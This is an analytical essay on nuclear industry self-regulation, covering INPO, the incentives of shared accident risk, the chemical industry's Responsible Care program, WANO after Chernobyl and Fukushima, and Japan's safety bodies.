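No law required US utilities to set up INPO, and belonging to it takes money and staff time and causes them some embarrassment. They accept this largely because an accident at one nuclear plant hurts the owners of all the others. INPO's founding chairman said that after Three Mile Island, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Joseph Rees, who reported the remark, used the same image in the title of his 1994 book about INPO.

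This shared fate arises partly because outsiders can rarely tell a careful company from a careless one, so they tend to judge all of them by the worst. Governments sometimes do the same. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), give the example of toxic waste dumps in the United States, where the government charged all chemical producers for the cleanup because it couldn't work out which companies had filled the dumps. Camacho notes that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and spurred Germany to close its reactors.

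Investors expect one operator's accident to hurt its rivals. Studies cited by Barnett and King found that electric utilities' shares fell as a group after Three Mile Island, and that a drug recall by one company cut the value of 50 rivals' shares by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company with the fault, even though it might have gained customers. When rivals gain from an accident, they have less reason to help prevent the next one.

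### What Rees means by communitarian self-regulation

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees calls the utilities' response communitarian self-regulation. The members of an industry agree on how a good company behaves ("industrial morality") and press one another to behave that way ("communal pressure"). A manager who puts off cleaning a reactor head may not have broken a federal rule, but he has fallen short of what other operators expect.

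Rees thought INPO had been very successful. Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry self-regulation*, argued more broadly that economists had neglected this kind of control and that it could be effective and efficient in at least some contexts. Nuclear power was an unusually favorable one. According to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Rees pointed out that the utilities were few, that they competed little, and that INPO had the NRC behind it. Together with shared fate and a finding from research on fisheries and forests, this gives five conditions that make self-regulation more likely to work:

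1. An accident at one company costs the others a great deal.
2. There are few companies.
3. The companies don't compete hard with one another.
4. Somebody competent can see how each company really performs.
5. Somebody can punish a company that doesn't do what it promised.

The fourth condition comes from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared fisheries, forests and groundwater. She found that they could protect these resources without a government or private owner in charge if they could negotiate rules, watch one another and enforce what they had agreed. For the fifth, Rees had in mind the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet."

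### The incentive in numbers

Suppose a safety measure costs an operator c a year and lowers its yearly chance of a serious accident by d. An accident costs that operator L and costs each of the other n − 1 operators S. An operator that thinks only of itself will pay for the measure if

c < dL

The operators as a group gain from it if

c < d(L + (n − 1)S)

A safety measure can save the whole group of operators far more than it saves the operator that pays for it. In an invented example, there are 50 operators, and a measure costs one of them $20 million a year and lowers its yearly chance of an accident by 0.002, or 1 in 500. An accident costs that operator $5 billion and each of the others $1 billion. The measure then saves the operator an average of 0.002 × $5 billion = $10 million a year, half its cost. It saves the group an average of 0.002 × ($5 billion + 49 × $1 billion) = $108 million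 a year.

If all 50 operators pay for the measure, each is $88 million a year better off than if none do. But each would do even better if the other 49 paid and it didn't, because it would save $20 million and give up only $10 million of protection. So without some penalty, none of them will pay.

The smallest penalty that closes the gap is c − dL, or $10 million a year in this example. If operators can hide what they are doing, the penalty has to rise to (c − dL)/q, where q is the chance of getting caught. If inspectors catch only one in four of those who skip the measure, the penalty must be $40 million.

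An insurer would struggle to impose a penalty that large by raising premiums. Even doubling what the South Texas Project paid for property cover in 2014 would close less than half the gap. A long shutdown like the one at Peach Bottom is a much bigger threat. Embarrassing a chief executive in front of other chief executives costs the company nothing, but it may still work because that person decides what to spend.

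Large companies need less pressure to adopt safety measures. If the 50 members are plants and one company owns seven of them, an accident at one plant would cost that company $5 billion there and $6 billion at its other six. The measure would save the company $22 million a year, so it would pay the $20 million even without the threat of a penalty.

Sharing a lesson is also much easier to justify than paying for a safety measure. If one operator's report lowers the chance of an accident at each of the other 49 by only 1 in 100,000, and each of those accidents would cost the reporting operator $1 billion, the report is worth 49 × 0.00001 × $1 billion = $490,000 to that operator. It has a selfish reason to send the report if the expense and embarrassment together matter less to it than $490,000. So rivals can have enough at stake in one another's accidents to tell one another about near misses,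 but not enough to pay for the safety measures those reports suggest.

The model assumes operators know how dangerous their plants are. Staff at Davis-Besse thought dry boric acid was nearly harmless, so they saw little benefit in cleaning the reactor head thoroughly. A larger penalty for an accident would not have corrected that belief.

### How the Price-Anderson Act makes utilities pay for one another

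Most of S depends on how regulators, investors and the public would react to an accident. The Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957, makes part of S a legal obligation. Each plant carries its own liability insurance. If an accident does more harm to the public than that insurance covers, the owners of all the large reactors in the country have to contribute, whether or not they were at fault. The maximum is now well over $100 million per reactor, payable in yearly installments, which is more than a tenth of the $1 billion in the example. NEIL's members have a similar obligation for damage to one another's plants.

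The Act also limits the industry's total payout. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that a limit on liability doesn't limit the harm an accident can do. In the model, the limit lowers L, because the operator doesn't pay for damage above it. The Act therefore gives an operator more reason to worry about other operators' plants but less reason to worry about its own.

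Devanney, a blogger who wants cheaper nuclear power, credits Price-Anderson with INPO's creation. He argues that Three Mile Island made plant owners realize they were insuring one another. But the most an owner could be charged was far smaller then, and Selby, the utility executive who described the industry's response in 1979, said the industry was fighting for the survival of nuclear power. This shared liability is probably a stronger reason for owners to stay together now than it was for creating INPO.

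### A test in the chemical industry

The chemical industry had its equivalent of Three Mile Island in December 1984, when poisonous gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989, members of the main US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the Responsible Care program.

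Every member of the association had to follow its codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but didn't say how much a company should cut its pollution. Each company set its own targets and judged its own progress in a yearly report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program, but by 2000 it had never done so.

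King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the pollution reports that 3,606 US plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, filed with the government from 1987 to 1996. The program's members included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

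Members were dirtier than similar companies when the program started, and in the main analysis they then improved more slowly than nonmembers. A second analysis found no significant effect of membership. It controlled for fixed differences between companies, so it depended on those that joined or left during the period. There is therefore good evidence that membership didn't speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed it down.

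The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Nonmembers improved faster after 1990, while members kept to about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The study measured pollution because accidents were too rare to judge any one company by.

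### Accidents stopped hurting rivals

Barnett and King found 92 accidents at US chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 that hurt or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal itself. They measured how the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations moved over the five days after each accident, compared with the moves predicted from the overall market.

| Period | Average fall in shares of other companies in the same line of business |
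|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

So Bhopal increased the harm that one company's accident did to the others, and that harm shrank after Responsible Care began. Barnett and King found no significant effect of the time since the disaster, which suggests that the harm did not shrink simply because people were forgetting Bhopal. They also found that before the program, an accident at a member of the association damaged other companies' shares by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a nonmember. Afterward this gap disappeared. A general recovery in the industry's reputation would not easily explain why the improvement was greater for accidents at members.

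Members were no better protected than nonmembers when another company had an accident. Barnett and King think the program worked by giving people more information about member companies before and after accidents. Companies opened their plants to visitors, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved its emergency information center.

Together, the two studies suggest that Responsible Care reduced S, the cost of an accident to other companies, without making its members clean up any faster. That can weaken the reason for self-regulation. In the earlier example, if good public relations cut S from $1 billion to $100 million, the measure would save the group only $19.8 million a year, so it would no longer be worth $20 million to them. An accident would be just as dangerous for people living nearby. King, quoted in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*,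 worries that such programs "may gain undue credence with stakeholders and regulators."

### Why INPO had more power than the chemical association

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies | Every US utility with a nuclear plant |
| Who judges a member | The company itself | A visiting team |
| What can happen to a bad performer | Offers of help; in theory, expulsion | Pressure on its chief executive and board; in theory, suspension |
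| Regulator's part | No role in checking compliance | The NRC can read the evaluations and close the plant |

King and Lenox think sanctions explain much of the difference. Bad companies may join a program that can't keep them out so they can hide among better ones, and if the program can't check what members do, they may adopt the codes on paper without changing anything at the plant. King and Lenox propose that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders," such as a government regulator or an independent certifier, who can see how a company is doing and punish it. Competitors make poor judges because they could use a penalty to hurt a rival, and antitrust law often limits the penalties a trade association can impose.

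King and Lenox also say that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. If that plant was Peach Bottom, their account overstates INPO's part, since the General Electric engineers supplied the information that led to the shutdown. Either way, utilities knew that the NRC could close a plant on its own evidence.

Comparing two industries can't show how much sanctions matter, because nuclear utilities were also fewer than chemical companies and all ran similar machines. Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with nonmembers as King and Lenox did. A better test would be whether Responsible Care improved once it had outside checks. The industry had begun to add them by 2002, when it told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that it had replaced its old codes and brought in a security program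 with third-party verification. Research on other industries also suggests that sanctions matter. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a direct way to punish companies that break the agreement came first among the conditions for success in comparisons of programs across several industries.

### Whether sharing depended on local monopolies

In 1979 most US utilities had a local monopoly, and state regulators set their prices to cover reasonable costs. A utility could therefore tell another how to avoid a shutdown without losing customers. Its customers also paid for much of its spending on safety. If an operator in the example could pass more than half of the $20 million on to its customers, its share would be less than the $10 million it saved, so it would have reason to spend the money even without a penalty.

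From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and many nuclear plants began selling power at market prices. In 2026 every utility with a nuclear plant still belonged to INPO. That doesn't prove plants remained as frank with one another, because a utility needs membership to buy insurance from NEIL. Still, a nuclear operator in a competitive market gains little from a rival's misfortune. One more idle reactor may raise the price of electricity slightly, but a serious accident could close every reactor in the country.

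Competition may even help in some industries. The Australian Treasury's *Industry environ. and market circumstances* lists a competitive market among the factors that make self-regulation more effective, because companies want to stand out or fear losing customers. This makes sense for a tanker owner whose customers read inspection reports, but less for a power plant, since households can't tell which plant their electricity came from. Shipping companies compete hard and still send their incident data to HiLo, although HiLo removes names before anyone else sees the results. Local monopolies probably made sharing easier for utilities without being essential to it.

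Devanney worries that INPO is itself a monopoly. He says the big utilities control it and don't want new competitors, and that it has become bloated because plants can't go elsewhere. He would have inspectors report to insurers and let plants choose among them, as shipowners choose a classification society. But the Erika had changed societies the year before, and its certificates were still valid when it sank. An inspector that depends on keeping customers may be cheaper than INPO but also more lenient.

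### The startups that hadn't joined

It is not yet clear whether new reactor companies will see their fate as tied to that of other operators. Many of these new companies are startups that have never built a reactor, and some want to run their own plants instead of selling reactors to utilities. In April 2026, Camacho asked the companies in the Department of Energy's pilot program for advanced reactors whether they would join INPO's programs. The pilot aimed to have reactors sustaining a nuclear reaction by July 4.

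| Company | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Natura Resources | Already in INPO's program for reactor suppliers |
| Oklo | Hoped to join the supplier program as early as 2026 |
| Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission, Last Energy | Possible, but no commitment |
| Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy | Replied without saying whether they would join |
| Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics | No reply |

Aalo gave the fullest explanation. Its adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said it was too early to commit because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors, and that fitting INPO's model to smaller reactors raised questions. Aalo would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. Scott Morris, the former NRC official, said that startups need to make money, and that newcomers who haven't seen INPO improve a plant's reliability are more likely to regard it as red tape.

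INPO executive Jeff Place replied that costs fall when plants work together, and that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. He also said INPO could help startups train operators, which utilities have usually done, and had invited startups onto a committee where they could influence how INPO works with them. That partly addresses Devanney's complaint about the big utilities.

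Place disagreed that the industry was turning away from INPO. INPO's supplier program had 11 companies, including Westinghouse, TerraPower and X-energy. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with another seven and was in early talks with five more. He said these were most of the leading companies in new nuclear power, and that the few INPO hadn't spoken to included some from the pilot program.

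The companies outside INPO may have the weakest reasons to join. A startup worth $500 million can't lose $5 billion in an accident, because it would go bankrupt first. The safety measure in the example would then save it at most $1 million a year, and the penalty needed to make the measure worthwhile would rise from $10 million to $19 million. The Price-Anderson charge applies only to large reactors, so it wouldn't tie a startup that runs only microreactors to other operators financially. A small reactor could probably do less physical harm, but the public might not make that distinction after an accident.

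The established utilities have much more to lose from a startup's accident than the startup does. Place warned of "the risk to the entire industry" if nuclear companies didn't work together. INPO can't make the startups join, but insurers use its standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, so a startup may need INPO to get insurance.

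## Exchange across borders after Chernobyl

American utilities can pressure a careless US operator through INPO, the insurers and the NRC. None of these can pressure a plant abroad, although an accident there can also hurt US utilities. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to share lessons and inspect one another's plants. Its members include companies owned by rival governments, and WANO has much less power over its members than INPO has over US utilities.

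### What the operators at Chernobyl didn't know

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. It was an RBMK, a type that only the Soviet Union built. An RBMK could become unstable at low power because its power rose as cooling water turned to steam. Because of a flaw in the control rods, pushing them in to stop the reactor could also briefly raise its power if operators had pulled nearly all of them out.

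Soviet specialists had seen signs of both problems. In 1975 an RBMK at the Leningrad plant became hard to control at low power, and some of its fuel was damaged. In 1983, tests at the new Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed the flaw in the control rods. But the Soviet government kept the Leningrad accident secret, and the operating instructions at Chernobyl gave no clear warning about the rods.

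Before Three Mile Island, American engineers were free to share the lesson of the stuck valve, but nobody did. Soviet engineers also faced state secrecy. That secrecy was most dangerous for Soviet plants, because no other country ran an RBMK and foreign operators could not have used much of what Soviet engineers knew. But the Chernobyl accident damaged the nuclear industry everywhere. In its own history, WANO says Chernobyl ended any illusion that operators could work solely within their own companies or countries.

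Operators held a planning meeting in Paris in October 1987, according to *Update on WANO* (Pate, 2002). Pate was INPO's president in the 1980s and, in 2002, was finishing five years as WANO's chairman. On May 15, 1989, operators met in Moscow to sign WANO's charter. Organizers said nearly all of the 150 nuclear plant operators, from 31 countries, attended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *P.M. Briefing*. Lord Marshall, who chaired Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board and became WANO's first chairman, told them it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us." WANO also aimed to improve the industry's public image.

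### How a plant ends up in a regional center

WANO has regional centers in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, each with its own board. According to WANO's *Governance and structure*, the main governing board has three members from each center, plus the chairman, president and chief executive. A London office oversees the organization.

Every WANO member must join at least one center, as Nawah, the United Arab Emirates' nuclear plant operator, explains in *Our stakeholders*. The company applies, and the governing board approves the affiliation. The membership list in WANO's *Year-End Highlights Report 2021* (2021), updated to July 2022, shows which centers the operators had joined.

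| Center | Where its members operate, with examples | One of its Chinese members |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | United States, Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa | Haiyang (Shandong Nuclear Power) |
| Moscow | Russia, Armenia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Hungary, Iran, Slovakia | Jiangsu Nuclear Power |
| Paris | France, United Kingdom, Spain, Sweden, Argentina, Ukraine | China General Nuclear Power |
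| Tokyo | Japan, South Korea, India, Pakistan, Taiwan | China National Nuclear |

An operator's WANO center often depends more on its reactor design than its location. Of Finland's two operators, for example, Fortum, which runs Soviet-designed reactors, belongs to the Moscow center, and TVO, which doesn't, belongs to the Paris center. Grouping operators by design gives a plant reviewers who know its equipment, but also makes it easier for the quality of the centers to diverge. In 2002 Pate listed the resources of some centers and the experience of some of their staff among WANO's main challenges.

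China's many new reactors have put pressure on this arrangement. WANO's members voted in February 2019 to open an office in Shanghai, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO to open branch office in China*. The office opened in November 2021, and INPO's *Our history* says Shanghai is becoming a fifth regional center.

### What members send in and get back

Suppose a plant in South Korea finds that its backup generators won't start because of a manufacturing fault. It reports the event to WANO, which includes it in a monthly summary for all members. If WANO considers the event significant, it can publish an analysis in a Significant Event Report, and members are expected to consider whether they have the same problem. Like INPO, WANO also issues Significant Operating Experience Reports, with recommendations that members are expected to carry out. It published its first in 1998, nine years after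 it was founded.

According to WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*, peer review teams later judge how well each plant has acted on these recommendations. The NRC and the owners' group failed to check in this way how well Davis-Besse had acted on the boric acid warnings.

WANO's first peer review took place at the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992. Teams now aim to visit each plant every four years and return for a follow-up after two. They also review new reactors before startup, and separate corporate reviews examine how decisions at a company's headquarters affect safety.

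The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organization of governments, also sends review teams to nuclear plants, and it has to publish what they find. WANO belongs to the operators and keeps its findings confidential. One of its officials argued in World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators* that confidentiality lets its teams be more forthright.

Members also send WANO performance data, such as how often a reactor is available and how much radiation its workers receive, so each plant can compare itself with others worldwide. If a plant needs help, its regional center can send a support mission, a team of experts who study the problem and suggest solutions.

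### How much members report

The best public figures on event reporting come from WANO's *2014 Year-End Highlights Report* (2014). Members submitted 2,352 event reports that year, 39 percent more than in 2013. With about 440 reactors worldwide, that is a little over five reports per reactor. Plants are unlikely to have had 39 percent more events in a single year, so most of the increase probably came from members reporting more of what happened.

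Members seem to have sent far fewer reports in earlier years. The database held 16,420 reports at the end of 2014. If WANO had kept every report it received, members had sent an average of fewer than 600 a year before 2014, or one to two per reactor.

These are worldwide totals, so they don't show whether a few members send most of the reports. An average of five per reactor could include plants that send none. In 2002 Pate acknowledged a "very small number of members whose participation is minimal." He meant participation in WANO generally, not just event reports, and he didn't name them.

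WANO produced seven analyses and three new Significant Event Reports from the 2014 reports. That is a small number, but plant staff have limited time to read about accidents at other plants.

The number of peer reviews grew slowly at first. WANO completed four in 1992 and had completed a total of 161 by the end of 2001. By the end of 2014 it had completed 618 in 31 countries and areas, including at least one at every member's station. It carried out 46 reviews and 27 follow-up visits in 2014.

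WANO also sent 213 support missions in 2014. About 70 percent of those from Atlanta and Paris dealt with weaknesses that a peer review had found, compared with 57.5 percent of Moscow's and 34.4 percent of Tokyo's. Plants in Tokyo's region may have fixed more of those weaknesses without help, or they may have been slower to ask for it.

### Whether plants improved

Pate's 2002 presentation includes an index of plant performance on which higher scores are better. Between 1990 and 2001, the median reactor's score rose from 73.9 to 95.3, and the score for the lowest quarter rose further, from 42.5 to 78.9. Workers' combined radiation exposure, averaged per reactor, fell by about half.

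The narrowing gap between the weakest and strongest plants is encouraging, because the weakest are the ones WANO most needs to reach. But plants near the top of the index had little room to improve, which would narrow the gap even if WANO had no effect. Operators also had other reasons to improve, such as the money they lost when a reactor sat idle. As with INPO, there were no non-members to compare WANO's members with.

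### Why WANO is weaker than INPO

WANO copied many of its programs from INPO, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*, but it could not copy the institutions that support INPO. A US utility that INPO suspends has to worry about its insurance and the NRC. WANO's members have no common insurer. Their national regulators differ in strictness and independence, and none has authority over a plant in another country.

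Many of WANO's members are state companies. At Peach Bottom, INPO could appeal to directors whose company was losing money while the plant stayed shut. At a state company, executives may answer to ministers who want the electricity and hope to avoid a scandal. The IAEA describes WANO as having "no direct association with governments," but one of its members, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, is a government body.

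Expulsion from WANO is a weak threat. It would embarrass a bad operator, but the operator would then stop sending reports and receiving visitors, and its neighbors would know less about a plant they had reason to worry about. WANO therefore has a strong reason to keep a member that contributes very little.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) relies mainly on embarrassment among colleagues. Chief executives share their plants' performance at its general meetings, and its officials regard this as a form of peer pressure. It probably works better on an executive who wants the respect of foreign colleagues than on one whose career depends entirely on a government at home.

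### What changed after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose owner, Tokyo Electric Power, belonged to WANO. The following month WANO set up a commission of 14 senior utility executives. WANO's members unanimously approved the commission's five recommendations at a meeting in Shenzhen, China, that October, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*.

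WANO told members that the Fukushima accident "was not a failure of WANO" but admitted gaps in its work on emergency preparedness, severe accidents, stored fuel and, to some extent, design. This was a generous self-assessment, because its reviews had concentrated on preventing accidents through good day-to-day operation, and a plant could do well in them and still be unprepared for a flood.

The commission's recommendations became 12 projects. In 2018, Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, said in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safety seven years on* that all 12 had been delivered.

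| Recommendation in 2011 | What WANO did | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cover more than accident prevention | Added emergency plans, severe accidents and fuel storage to its work | Doesn't evaluate a plant's design or recommend changes to it |
| Plan a worldwide response to accidents | Set up on-call staff at each center and quick notices to chief executives | Depends on members for information and experts |
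| Make WANO more credible | Reviewed plants more often, reviewed headquarters and graded plants from 1 (best) to 5 | Findings stay confidential |
| Make WANO more visible | Used social media, videos and a new website | Explains how WANO works, not how plants perform |
| Improve the quality of its services | Began assessing its own offices every four years | A 2014 follow-up found that some earlier weaknesses needed more work |

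Grading was one of the hardest changes to agree on. The governing board didn't approve it until September 2014, and WANO called it a "cultural shift." INPO had been grading US plants since at least the mid-1980s.

The exclusion of design is important because a seawall that is too low is a design problem. WANO's teams now use information about a plant's design to guide their reviews and check how the company manages the reactor's safety features. They could ask whether the company had kept its flood estimates up to date, but they wouldn't tell it to build a higher wall.

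The plan may also have lost its toughest element, sanctions against members that didn't comply. A news item reposted by Kearney (2011), in *WANO expands scope of activities*, said these would apply, but Prozesky's account of the 12 projects doesn't mention them. A blog repost is thin evidence of what members had agreed to, but it would be surprising for Prozesky to leave out a system of penalties.

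WANO had difficulty keeping up the more frequent reviews it had promised. It planned to review every operating reactor between October 2015 and October 2019, but the pandemic then made travel difficult. For new reactors in 2021, it relied more on plants' own assessments and on WANO staff who already lived in the country. In some cases, simulator instructors from the plant's own organization led the observations of control room crews, using scenarios that WANO had approved. This let reviews go ahead, but at those plants it weakened the main advantage of peer review, which is observation by outsiders.

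### The war in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Energoatom, the state company that ran Ukraine's nuclear plants, belonged to WANO's Moscow center. Russian troops seized its Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, in early March. Energoatom's head, Petro Kotin, then appealed to WANO's other centers, according to Ukrinform's *Energoatom asks world nuclear community to stop Russia’s nuclear terrorism*. He asked them to:

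- let Energoatom work with the Paris or Atlanta center;
- create a new center for operators of VVERs, the pressurized water reactors that the Soviet Union developed, and consider closing the Moscow center;
- call for a no-fly zone and a ban on Russian forces within 30 km of nuclear sites;
- consider sending urgent missions to Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia without the Moscow center's involvement.

WANO granted the first request quickly. On March 31 its board moved Energoatom and all its plants to the Paris center, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). A separate member, the company that looks after the closed Chernobyl plant, made the same move in July, according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022).

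The Moscow center stayed open. Rosenergoatom, Russia's state operator, was still a member in July 2022, as were operators in Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary and Slovakia that used the same center. In the foreword to its report on 2021, WANO offered support to all nuclear plants and referred to "the conflict currently taking place in Ukraine" but did not mention Russia.

WANO's board met in Prague in October 2022 and discussed Zaporizhzhia. Russian President Vladimir Putin had by then issued a decree transferring the plant to Russian control, which Ukraine called void. According to World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*, the board warned that conditions there might already be making it hard for staff to work safely. It called for an end to interference with the operator's work and resolved that no member's plant should become "isolated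 from the industry." WANO's chief executive, Ingemar Engkvist, said he would normally have sent a peer review team immediately but couldn't until its safety was assured.

WANO has continued to include Russia. Rosenergoatom's chief executive, Alexander Shutikov, attended WANO's 2024 general meeting in Abu Dhabi, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. WANO also still lists Moscow among its regional centers.

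Ukraine has a strong argument that an operator from a country that shells and occupies a nuclear plant should not belong to a safety organization. But expelling Rosenergoatom would not have freed Zaporizhzhia, and it would have cut other operators off from the company with the most experience of running Russian-designed reactors. WANO's compromise meant that Ukrainian plants did not have to give a center in Moscow access. It did much less for Zaporizhzhia, because Energoatom, the member that brought the plant into the Paris center, can't let reviewers in or ensure that anyone there acts on their findings.

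## Self-regulation in Japan before and after Fukushima

When a tsunami wrecked its Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, Tokyo Electric Power belonged to both WANO and a Japanese organization that carried out peer reviews and shared lessons. The Japanese organization was the second of three that the country's nuclear companies have set up, each after an accident or a scandal. The third, the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI), copied much from INPO. JANSI had existed for 13 years when Chubu Electric Power admitted in January 2026 that its staff had probably manipulated earthquake data for the Hamaoka nuclear plant.

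### Three bodies in thirteen years

In September 1999, workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, northeast of Tokyo, poured too much enriched uranium into a tank and set off a chain reaction. Two of them died. Utilities and other nuclear companies then formed the Nuclear Safety Network, which carried out peer reviews and circulated safety information, according to World Nuclear News' *Japanese industry bolsters nuclear safety cooperation* (2012). The government also strengthened its Nuclear Safety Commission, which double-checked the regulator's work. The commission's staff grew from 20 to 92, according to the IAEA.

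In 2002 the public learned that Tokyo Electric had falsified inspection records for years, partly to hide cracks in its reactors. An inspector who worked for a contractor had told the government in 2000, and officials had given his name to the company. Tokyo Electric's president resigned, and the company had to shut down all its reactors for checks.

The Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI) absorbed the network in 2005 and made it the Safety Culture Division. The division regularly reviewed nuclear fuel cycle companies and adapted each review to the company's structure. Another division analyzed operating experience, a job it took over from the utilities' research institute. JANTI had 123 member companies, according to World Nuclear News. Only about ten companies in Japan ran power reactors, so most members had no reactor to inspect.

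### Why JANTI carried little weight

JANSI replaced JANTI in November 2012. ATOMICA (2014), a Japanese online encyclopedia of nuclear energy, explains that the industry needed a body with more independence and more power to push companies forward or hold them back. This implies that JANTI had too little of both, but does not explain why.

The best-supported explanation is that JANTI had no strong regulator backing it. *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (Katsuta and Suzuki, 2020) calls the failure of the regulatory system one of the main causes of the accident. The regulator at the time belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, concluded in 2012 that the utilities had in effect captured their regulators, and it called the accident man-made. At Peach Bottom, even INPO's lowest grade had not been enough to bring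 about change until the NRC shut the plant, and a Japanese utility that ignored JANTI had much less to fear from its regulator.

JANTI may also have failed to get chief executives' attention. The evidence is indirect. JANSI's founders set up a regular meeting of all the chief executives, which they would have had little need for if JANTI's reviews already reached them. Grades might also have helped JANTI get their attention, but would probably not have made up for a weak regulator.

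Borrowing staff from member companies is a weaker explanation, because INPO also does this and can still be harsh. The practice could do more harm in Japan, where reviewers often expect to spend the rest of their careers at the company that lent them.

### The foreign warnings before 2011

At Fukushima Daiichi, seawater flooded most of the emergency generators and the electrical panels that distributed their power. Without electricity, the operators couldn't keep three reactors cool. Events and rules abroad had given Japan several reasons to prepare for this.

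In December 1999, a storm pushed water over the dikes at Le Blayais, a French plant on the Gironde estuary, and disabled some of its safety equipment. The plant's owner, Électricité de France, then reassessed flood risk at its other plants and improved their protection. In Japan, most of the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi remained in basements.

The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 flooded seawater pumps at the Madras nuclear plant in southern India, though the plant shut down safely. The warning reached Japan, where the regulator and the utilities formed a study group on flooding in 2006. The Diet commission found that the regulator and Tokyo Electric had both known since then that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima site could cut off all power. Tokyo Electric still didn't build any protection, and the regulator didn't require it to.

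Since 1988, the United States has required nuclear plants to show that they can cope for a limited time without normal or emergency AC power. Japanese guidance let plants disregard a long blackout, on the assumption that power would soon return. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC also ordered US plants to prepare ways of cooling the fuel if an explosion or fire destroyed a large part of the site. American officials briefed the Japanese regulator, which didn't tell the utilities. The Diet commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident if the regulator had passed them on and Tokyo Electric had adopted them.

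Tokyo Electric and the regulator both knew about Madras but did not act on its lesson. JANTI could have pressed the company about it. JANTI could do little about the American measures, because the officials who were briefed on them kept the information to themselves and it never reached the company.

Tokyo Electric also had a warning from its own engineers, who calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the plant, far higher than the plant could withstand. In *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter in a ten-year inquiry into the accident, Okuyama (2026) writes that criminal investigations and trials revealed how managers put off preparing for a tsunami. He considers the company's reform "still only midway."

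Acton and Hibbs argued in a 2012 study for the Carnegie Endowment that the plant would have withstood the tsunami if its owner had upgraded it to the best international practice. INPO concluded that year that when new information suggests a plant's design assumptions may be wrong, the operator should promptly work out how bad the consequences could be and consider temporary protection while it studies the question. Moving generators uphill takes years, but a company can seal doors and store portable pumps on high ground much sooner.

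### What JANSI took from INPO

The utilities' federation modeled JANSI on INPO and WANO, according to ENEWSPF's *Japan's Nuclear Companies Establish INPO-Style Nuclear Safety Institute* (2012). The federation's chairman, Makoto Yagi, admitted to "insufficient efforts in the past." In a presentation on its design, JANSI (2013) asked whether the industry had been working to improve safety or had been content to comply with the rules.

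| Feature | INPO | JANSI in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 1 (best) to 5, given to the chief executive | None mentioned |
| Chief executives | Annual conference | Meeting about four times a year, where the chairman advises them directly and they commit to improvements |
| Insurance | Membership needed for the main property cover; a bad grade can raise the price | No link mentioned |
| Who decides on an evaluation | INPO, although most of its board members run companies it grades | The chairman alone |
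| Staff | More than 400 by 1986; about a third of technical staff now on loan | About 140; share on loan not given |
| Plant visits | About every two years, alternating full and smaller reviews | About two weeks, with a follow-up after two years |

JANSI's meeting of chief executives appears stronger in design than INPO's because it is more frequent and each executive hears safety problems discussed in front of the others. Each plant also has a senior JANSI representative who visits between reviews to check progress. But an executive who breaks a promise to JANSI may suffer little more than embarrassment. If JANSI has since added grades or a link to insurance, that would bring it closer to INPO.

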